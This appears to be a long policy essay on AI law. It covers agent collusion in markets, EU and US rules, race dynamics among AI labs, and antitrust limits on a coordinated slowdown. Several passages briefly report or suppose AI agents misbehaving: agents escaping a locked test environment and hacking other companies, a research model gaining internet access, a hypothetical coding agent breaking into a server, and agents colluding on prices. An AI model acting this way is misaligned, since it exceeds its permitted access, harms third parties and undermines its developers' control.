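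An online marketplace is the easiest place to try such an institution, since its operator can already see every sale and remove sellers. The operator could also act against conduct that no law forbids, which *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) calls deviant. Its example is two agents that collude to distort marketplace prices. But an operator that earns a commission on sales may gain from higher prices, and one that sells its own goods has a reason to penalise competitors.

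When agents from three organisations in the simulated town shared a biased central host, it allowed 71 crimes by its own organisation's agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The agents kept sending it reports and never proposed removing the host's agents.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues found no crimes or false convictions in ten runs that replaced the host with a signed record every organisation could check. All three researchers designed part of the system they tested, and the agents had no means of attacking it. In a real market, such a record could prove how many lamps A sold and which penalties followed, but it could not settle what the rules should be or prove that A had reported its true costs.

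Competing firms should not run the institution, because a cartel would want a body that collects data on each firm's output and fines those that depart from set market shares. A competition authority would be a better choice. It would need prompt access to sales data and the power to impose penalties, and firms would need a way to appeal. The dispute over Germany's fuel inquiry shows that even an authority's power to request information can take years to settle.

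An authority would still have little power over agents that could trade elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that no single actor controls how separate an agent economy is from the ordinary one. Even counting the firms could be hard, because one owner might operate several agents under different names. Xu and colleagues find that this can leave the same trace in market data as a conspiracy. They suggest measuring how many independent decision-makers a market contains instead of trying to tell the two apart.

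*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes enforcement by the agents' trading partners. Once someone has verified a breach, each partner would limit its dealings with the offending agent until it made amends. This might work against an agent that fails to deliver goods, because its partners lose money and so have a reason to punish it. Collusion is harder to punish this way, because B is the competitor best placed to notice that A has stopped making fans, and B profits from it. Buyers' agents would have to impose the sanction, and if A and B were the only sellers, the buyers would have no other supplier.

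## AI laws that ban practices and laws that require risk management

Current AI law mostly regulates the companies that build and use AI, one at a time, and gives buyers' agents no such job. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a list of practices and requires the makers of the most capable models to look for risks and reduce them. California and New York have mainly chosen the second approach. Congress is considering bills that would add licences, government standards and liability.

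### What the EU bans

The original Article 5, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, bans eight practices. Nobody may sell or use an AI system to:

- manipulate or deceive people into decisions that do significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty in a way that does significant harm
- score people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
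- predict from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime
- build a face recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

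Most of these bans are conduct rules. A company that scrapes millions of faces into a database breaks the Act even if nobody ever searches it. But the first two bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

*Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions for the manipulation ban, all of which must be met. The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, according to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But DLA Piper (2025) points out that nobody has to prove a human intended to deceive, and Freshfields notes that the harm can be financial.

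Suppose two shops use chatbots that falsely claim an offer ends in five minutes. One sells kettles, and its customers lose a few euros each. The other sells fitted kitchens on credit, and some customers end up with loans they can't repay. Probably only the second shop has broken Article 5 of the EU AI Act. An older EU law on unfair commercial practices bans the false deadline regardless of how much harm it causes.

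The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Users break them only by trying to make such images. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition is a rule about design, so an image generator without filters can be illegal even if its maker did not intend that use.

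Lawmakers wrote these bans two years after they passed the original list, when "nudification" apps had already spread. A list of forbidden acts tends to lag behind new practices. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A duty to look for systemic risk

The Act has different rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

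artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the definition. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In finance, systemic risk comes from the way firms affect one another. Here it comes from what a model can do.

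Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

1. test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce possible systemic risks across the EU
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The provider assesses the risk, and the article doesn't set an acceptable level. Providers can comply by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It requires each provider to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and to hold back a model that doesn't meet them. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

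Article 55 is a conduct rule, although its purpose is to prevent bad outcomes. A provider that does no testing breaks the Act even if its model never hurts anyone. If it tests carefully but misses a danger, it may have complied even when harm follows, though it has to report any serious incident. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and, if the results are worrying enough, ask the provider to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

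### Four shopping agents that each comply

Suppose four companies each offer an agent that shops for people, and each agent serves a fifth of all shoppers. The remaining fifth shop for themselves and always compare prices. The agents could compare prices too, but buying from the first reliable shop is quicker.

Every shop pays €40 for a pair of headphones. As in Siemroth's model of petrol stations, each shop adds a markup equal to a constant, here €4, divided by the share of customers who compare prices.

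| Agents that stop comparing | Shoppers covered by a comparison | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | €44.00 |
| One | 80% | €45.00 |
| Two | 60% | €46.67 |
| Three | 40% | €50.00 |
| Four | 20% | €60.00 |

The price rises by €1 when the first company drops comparison and by a further €10 when the fourth does, although their agents do the same thing. A company that tests its agent in a market where everyone else compares will find a price increase of about 2%, which it could reasonably consider acceptable. If all four run that test and go ahead, the price rises by 36%.

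Any one of the companies could then bring the price down to €50 by making its agent compare again. But none has much reason to go first, because the company that did would make its users wait longer for every purchase, while the lower price would benefit everyone, including its competitors' users.

EU law does not seem to require anyone to act. The agents deceive nobody, so the manipulation ban doesn't apply. Each shop responds to its own customers, and the shops have not agreed on a price. Article 82 of the Act lets authorities order changes to a high-risk system that obeys every rule but still presents a risk, but shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That power resembles Germany's power to intervene in a market without an offence. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into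 products, so the power would be slow to arrive even for the systems it covers.

Article 55 might apply if the agents run on large enough models, because the definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the EU market. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and buying from the first reliable shop takes very little capability. The code of practice lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, but these agents don't collude. A company also couldn't test all four agents together, because it would have access only to its own.

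The AI Office is better placed to find the problem. The 2026 amendments give it exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms. It might therefore supervise all four agents, and it can order their providers to give it access and explanations. It could run the agents together in a simulated market and watch the price reach €60. But its task is to enforce the Act, and if each provider has complied, it may have no violation to act on.

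Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that better drafting cannot solve this kind of problem. They start from four conditions that a fair way of assigning responsibility to individuals should meet:

- Nobody is responsible for a result they did not help to cause.
- Nobody's responsibility goes beyond what they could have predicted.
- For every kind of result, someone bears more than a trivial share.
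- The shares add up to the whole result.

The theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents influence each other. Within the paper's mathematical model, no such method can meet all four conditions once the agents are autonomous enough. The headphones example illustrates the conflict but is not an instance of the theorem. If each company could foresee only the €1 that its own agent would add, the four companies together can be responsible for at most €4 of the €16 increase, and nobody is responsible for the other €12.

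The law doesn't have to meet all four conditions, so it still has options despite this result, though each may be unfair to someone. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, often gives up the second condition. Segerson's charge on total pollution gives up the last, because the farms' payments need not equal the damage. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants liable together for harm it cannot divide among them.

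### Platforms that must assess their effect on society

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to regulating combined effects. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, how their service contributes to problems such as the spread of illegal goods and posts, distorted elections, and harm to public health, children or fundamental rights. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

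These assessments must cover what users do to one another. If a false rumour spreads because a million people each share it once, the platform still has to consider whether its recommendations helped it spread. Fundamental rights under Article 34 include consumer protection, so if the four agents did all their shopping on one very large marketplace, that marketplace might have to assess the effect on prices. If they bought from hundreds of separate shops, no platform would have that duty.

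The enforcement record is mixed. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not met its duty to assess the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok withdrew the rewards and promised not to bring them back, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding.

Other cases have moved more slowly. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over how it handled the risk of illegal content and disinformation. Two years later it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers. These breaches of fairly specific duties were easier to prove than a failure to reduce a risk to society.

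The Temu case shows that a company can produce a risk assessment that gives a regulator little information. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that the online marketplace had relied in its assessment on general information about the industry instead of looking closely at its own sales. Officials learned more by measuring the outcome with test shoppers, who found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including unsafe baby toys.

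### State laws with a company's own rules

American states have moved away from liability since 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasize transparency more.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must follow that framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Both laws regulate conduct, but they are unusual in having each company write many of the rules it must follow.

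Both laws also limit which harms count. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a catastrophic risk must involve death, injury or property damage from a "single incident". California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. At $16 a purchase, the four shopping agents would cost buyers $1 billion after 62.5 million sales. Those losses would not count, because they would come from separate purchases and overpaying for headphones is not property damage.

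The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, left out the words "single incident", and its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. This would help an agency spot slow or repeated harm, though the draft would still be poorly suited to a problem like overpriced headphones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework proposed until then, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

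### Three federal bills and liability for unintended actions

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
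|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards |

MONITOR's licensing requirement would be a conduct rule, because a company would break it by releasing a model without approval, however safe the model was. SAFE's standards would mostly be design rules. SAFE would also let officials require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop it, such as computing power. A limit on inputs would work more like a design rule, but a limit on growth would be an outcome rule for one company, because compliance would depend on a measured result.

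The power to block a model does not fit these categories well, because it depends on an official's forecast of danger and requires neither a forbidden act nor a measured result. Its reach depends on how serious and certain the danger has to be. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft by the AI company Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this threshold could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The threshold would exclude harm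 that builds up through ordinary transactions.

SAFE's most unusual provision would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Suppose a coding agent needs a file and breaks into another company's server to get it. The developer would owe compensation even if the model had met every safety standard. This is an outcome rule because liability depends on what the model did to someone else, not on how carefully the developer worked. It avoids the need to prove a program's intent, and it gives developers a reason to prevent failures that no official has thought of.

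It would be hard to apply to the shopping agents. People who shop for themselves are third parties, and they pay €60 like everyone else. But each agent bought quickly from a reliable shop, as its developer intended. Only the effect on prices was unintended, and it resulted from the shops' decisions and the other three agents. A court would need a further rule, such as joint and several liability, to make anyone pay.

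The provision would also be weak against the largest harms. Shavell's argument about actors with few assets applies even to a developer worth $100 billion if its model could cause $10 trillion in damage. This is a good reason to combine liability with rules that apply before harm occurs.

Trahan's separate liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

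The next table classifies the main European and American provisions and applies each to the shopping agents.

| Provision | What triggers it | Kind of rule | Does it cover the shopping agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on scraping faces | Building the database | Conduct | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | The technique, plus actual or likely harm | Conduct, with an outcome condition | No |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes, as it applies to general image generators | Missing safeguards | Design | No |
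| AI Act, Article 55 | Failing to assess, reduce or report risks | Conduct | Perhaps, but each one separately |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Failing to assess or reduce a platform's risks | Conduct | Only on a very large platform |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Failing to publish or follow a framework, or to report | Conduct | No |
| MONITOR licence | Releasing a model without approval | Conduct | Only if their models need a licence |
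| SAFE safety standards | A model that falls short of them | Mostly design | Only if a standard covers such effects |
| SAFE liability | Harm from a model's unintended action | Outcome | Probably not |
| Power to block a model | A forecast of serious danger | None of the three | Very unlikely |

### Control or paperwork

Critics of risk-management duties object that companies end up setting their own rules. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations cite that summer's incidents involving several AI agents and argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). A company that promises little in its framework has little to follow, and a reader of the framework may not be able to tell whether the promised tests would catch anything.

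Supporters answer that officials don't know enough to write the standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, says in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He prefers competing independent verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", and sees the FRONTIER Act as a step towards that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and carry out safety frameworks. Courts and regulators can also compare a published framework with what the company did.

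The argument about knowledge works well for dangers inside a single model, which its developer can study better than anyone. It is much weaker for the shopping agents, because no developer knows what the other three will do. Competition among verifiers could also go wrong. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, but a company that disliked one evaluator's report could hire another the next year.

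The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. But a testing requirement has little effect unless the government also hires people who can run the tests. The institute thinks that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but that the framework it reviews has not yet turned that principle into a workable standard.

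Farms in the Everglades must have plans, and the water district also checks the area's total phosphorus, which shows whether the plans are working collectively. The AI laws require plans and reports but set no similar total to check.

SAFE's government evaluators could supply part of that missing measurement, because they would have access to several companies' models and could test them in the same simulated market. Their main job under the draft is to test each company's models before the company uses or releases them, so Congress would have to ask for joint tests. Those tests could also take a long time to begin. Emergency powers to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would not apply for 18 months.

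## AI companies' race and the request for an antitrust exemption

Until Congress passes such a law, the leading AI companies could agree to slow down, and some of their chief executives want to. But because the companies are competitors, American law might treat that agreement like an agreement to fix prices. A ban on agreements often fails to end high prices, and here it may keep the companies in an equilibrium that both they and the public would like to leave.

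### Why each developer hurries

Suppose A and B now develop AI models, and each can either spend six extra months on safety tests or release its model at once. If the profits are the same as in the shop example, with testing in place of the high price, each earns 4 more by releasing at once, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the extra tests and earn 6 each instead of 10. Unlike the shops' low prices, which benefit shoppers, these early releases may leave the public worse off.

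In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how such a race affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's, and both know it. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the other at 0.5, and a disaster at 0.

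| | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both fully safe | 1 | 1 | A | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B secretly cuts safety | 1 | just under 0.8 | B | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If A were any safer, B would have a reason to overtake it. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and would gain more from that than the 0.25 it would get from losing. Both teams would gain if both were fully safe, but B would then gain even more by cheating, so A needs a way to check what B is doing.

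These values are invented, but they illustrate why close rivals are dangerous. If A's lead were only 0.05, the chance of disaster would be 90%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Inspections could therefore increase the risk if they reveal how capable a rival is as well as how careful it is.

Developers release many models, so they might keep testing without an agreement, just as two sellers can keep prices high without one. But each developer would have to notice quickly when another stopped testing, and expect the competition to last. If a company expects that whichever firm automates AI research first will leave the others far behind, it has little reason to protect future cooperation.

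In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Notebookcheck stresses that this is not a request to stop now. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

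### Reasons to doubt the trap

The trap depends on the payoffs. If accidents caused by hurrying also reduced a developer's expected payoff by more than 4, testing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. OpenAI had such an accident in July, when its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. But a developer may bear only a small part of the damage from a serious accident, and it has less reason to prevent losses it doesn't have to pay for.

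Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see, but Amodei heads a company that benefits from the theory. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to the front to set an example also makes its rivals race faster.

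The EU's competition chief argued in September that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Customers can leave a company whose agents delete their files, but they have much less reason to leave if the agents harm only strangers.

Earlier appeals for a pause failed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that competition prevents companies from slowing down. In 2023 an open letter asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. But some companies may have disagreed with the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers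 of stronger ones.

A company may also have selfish reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In the model, team A is certain to win if both teams are fully safe. The slowdown can still be a good idea, since team B gains from it too, but A's advantage is a good reason not to let A write the terms.

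### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Companies that agree to delay their models are agreeing to limit output for a while. Felstead explains that courts normally treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, just like price fixing.

Safety is an especially weak excuse because the Supreme Court has already rejected it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would endanger the public, since an engineer who won a job with the lowest fee might design a bridge less carefully. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition was harmful in its own industry.

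Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But bad engineering also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer, such as drivers crossing a badly designed bridge, so AI differs from the engineers' case mainly in scale.

The rule has a sensible purpose. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, argues that competition agencies lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that firms would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. A court that refuses to judge whether a fixed price is reasonable avoids a hard question and does buyers little harm, but refusing to ask whether a pause would prevent a disaster could do much more harm.

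The details of a pause affect the legal risk. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which would work as follows:

1. Evaluators test each advanced model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

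If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest option. A less risky option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would tell them all when to pause. This resembles the casino hotels' use of one software vendor, and a court could ask whether the companies had also agreed with one another. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

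### The request and the replies

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading AI developers that working together could bring antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

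The dispute became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

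AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that Altman committed OpenAI to one of the proposals and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360 reports that another senior US official was more cautious, saying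 that enforcers needed to hear more before judging any collaboration.

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

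This suspicion is reasonable when the exemption is broad, because companies that are allowed to discuss when to release models can easily start discussing what to charge for them. The suspicion is less convincing when the exemption covers only test results and pauses, especially if officials attend the meetings. Ferguson's point about entry applies to both kinds of exemption, because an agreed limit on progress could stop a newcomer from catching up.

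Four consumers had meanwhile sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had already agreed to slow down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need a waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies can support a proposal without agreeing to carry it out, and each could have its own reasons to slow down. Even so, the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to tell their chief executives to stop replying to each other in public.

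### Which lawful routes change the choice

Companies can slow down legally in several ways, but a legal slowdown doesn't necessarily remove the reason to hurry.

| Route | Legal position | Does it remove the reason to hurry? |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Lawful | No, unless others follow |
| Common testing standards | Usually lawful if each company still decides when to release | Only if customers or governments insist on them |
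| Official review letter | Federal agencies signal that they won't sue, but others still can | No, though it makes an agreement less risky |
| Statutory exemption | Protects the agreements it covers | Only if companies sign and can punish cheating |
| Rule imposed on all | Obeying it is not a conspiracy | Yes, for companies within its reach, if penalties are high enough |

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company unilaterally stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This shows that a developer can stop briefly after a failure of its own, but not that it could stop for six months while its rivals continued. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

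Anthropic has since gone further. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is shorter, as one would expect from a company that would slow down more if its rivals had to do the same, although a company gives up little by calling for a strict law until it passes. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to think the company had sacrificed much.

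Other companies can legally follow Anthropic's example for their own reasons, just as a shop can match a competitor's price. Outside evaluators could make this shared caution more stable by quickly revealing when a company has stopped being careful. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Faster reactions among AI companies would help, because a developer gains less from hurrying if its rivals notice at once, whereas a regulator that wants lower prices has reason to slow sellers' reactions.

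Common standards can specify how to test a model without setting its release date. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors thinks a standards organisation could address safety under current law, while another warns that industries have often used safety to justify standards that limit competition. Standards help customers compare models, but company A still loses sales if it spends six months on a test that company B skips.

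A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. The two agencies have also opened a public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a letter would leave a large legal risk for companies that agreed to a pause, because state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

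A statutory exemption could remove that risk, but A and B would still have to sign an agreement and enforce it. If their contract imposed a penalty of more than 4 for skipping the tests, both would do better to test. A third developer that refused to sign could still hurry, and it would gain more from doing so the more careful A and B were.

A rule imposed on every developer solves this problem, at least within one country. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that stops because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Amodei's waiting period would be a conduct rule of this kind. The same penalty of more than 4 would also work, and the government would collect it without anyone's consent. The pending federal bills could provide such a rule, but it would not bind developers in China. American officials fear that a slowdown at home would let those developers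 take the lead.

### A lawsuit to stop everyone

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models without waiting for Congress. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

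Four of the five defendants therefore face one suit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down and another that demands that they stop. The suits are legally compatible because the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, not court orders. An order against all five would work like a rule imposed on everyone, since none would have to trust the others to stop. A company that wants to slow down but fears that its rivals won't might therefore be better off losing the second suit.

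California's law is also more open to arguments about results, because some of the state's courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The Supreme Court refused to make a similar inquiry for the engineers. But the nonprofits still have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping work that no specific law forbids. A chief executive's warning is evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it is weak evidence of the risk's size.

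The judge would then face a version of Turner's question about what to order. An order to stop is clearer than an order to ignore rivals, but it would have to define which models count as the most advanced, what research may continue, and when the companies may resume. Anthropic has acknowledged that any credible pause needs such terms and someone to apply them. A court that kept revising the terms as the technology changed would become the industry's regulator, with no technical staff of its own and no authority over developers that the nonprofits had not sued.
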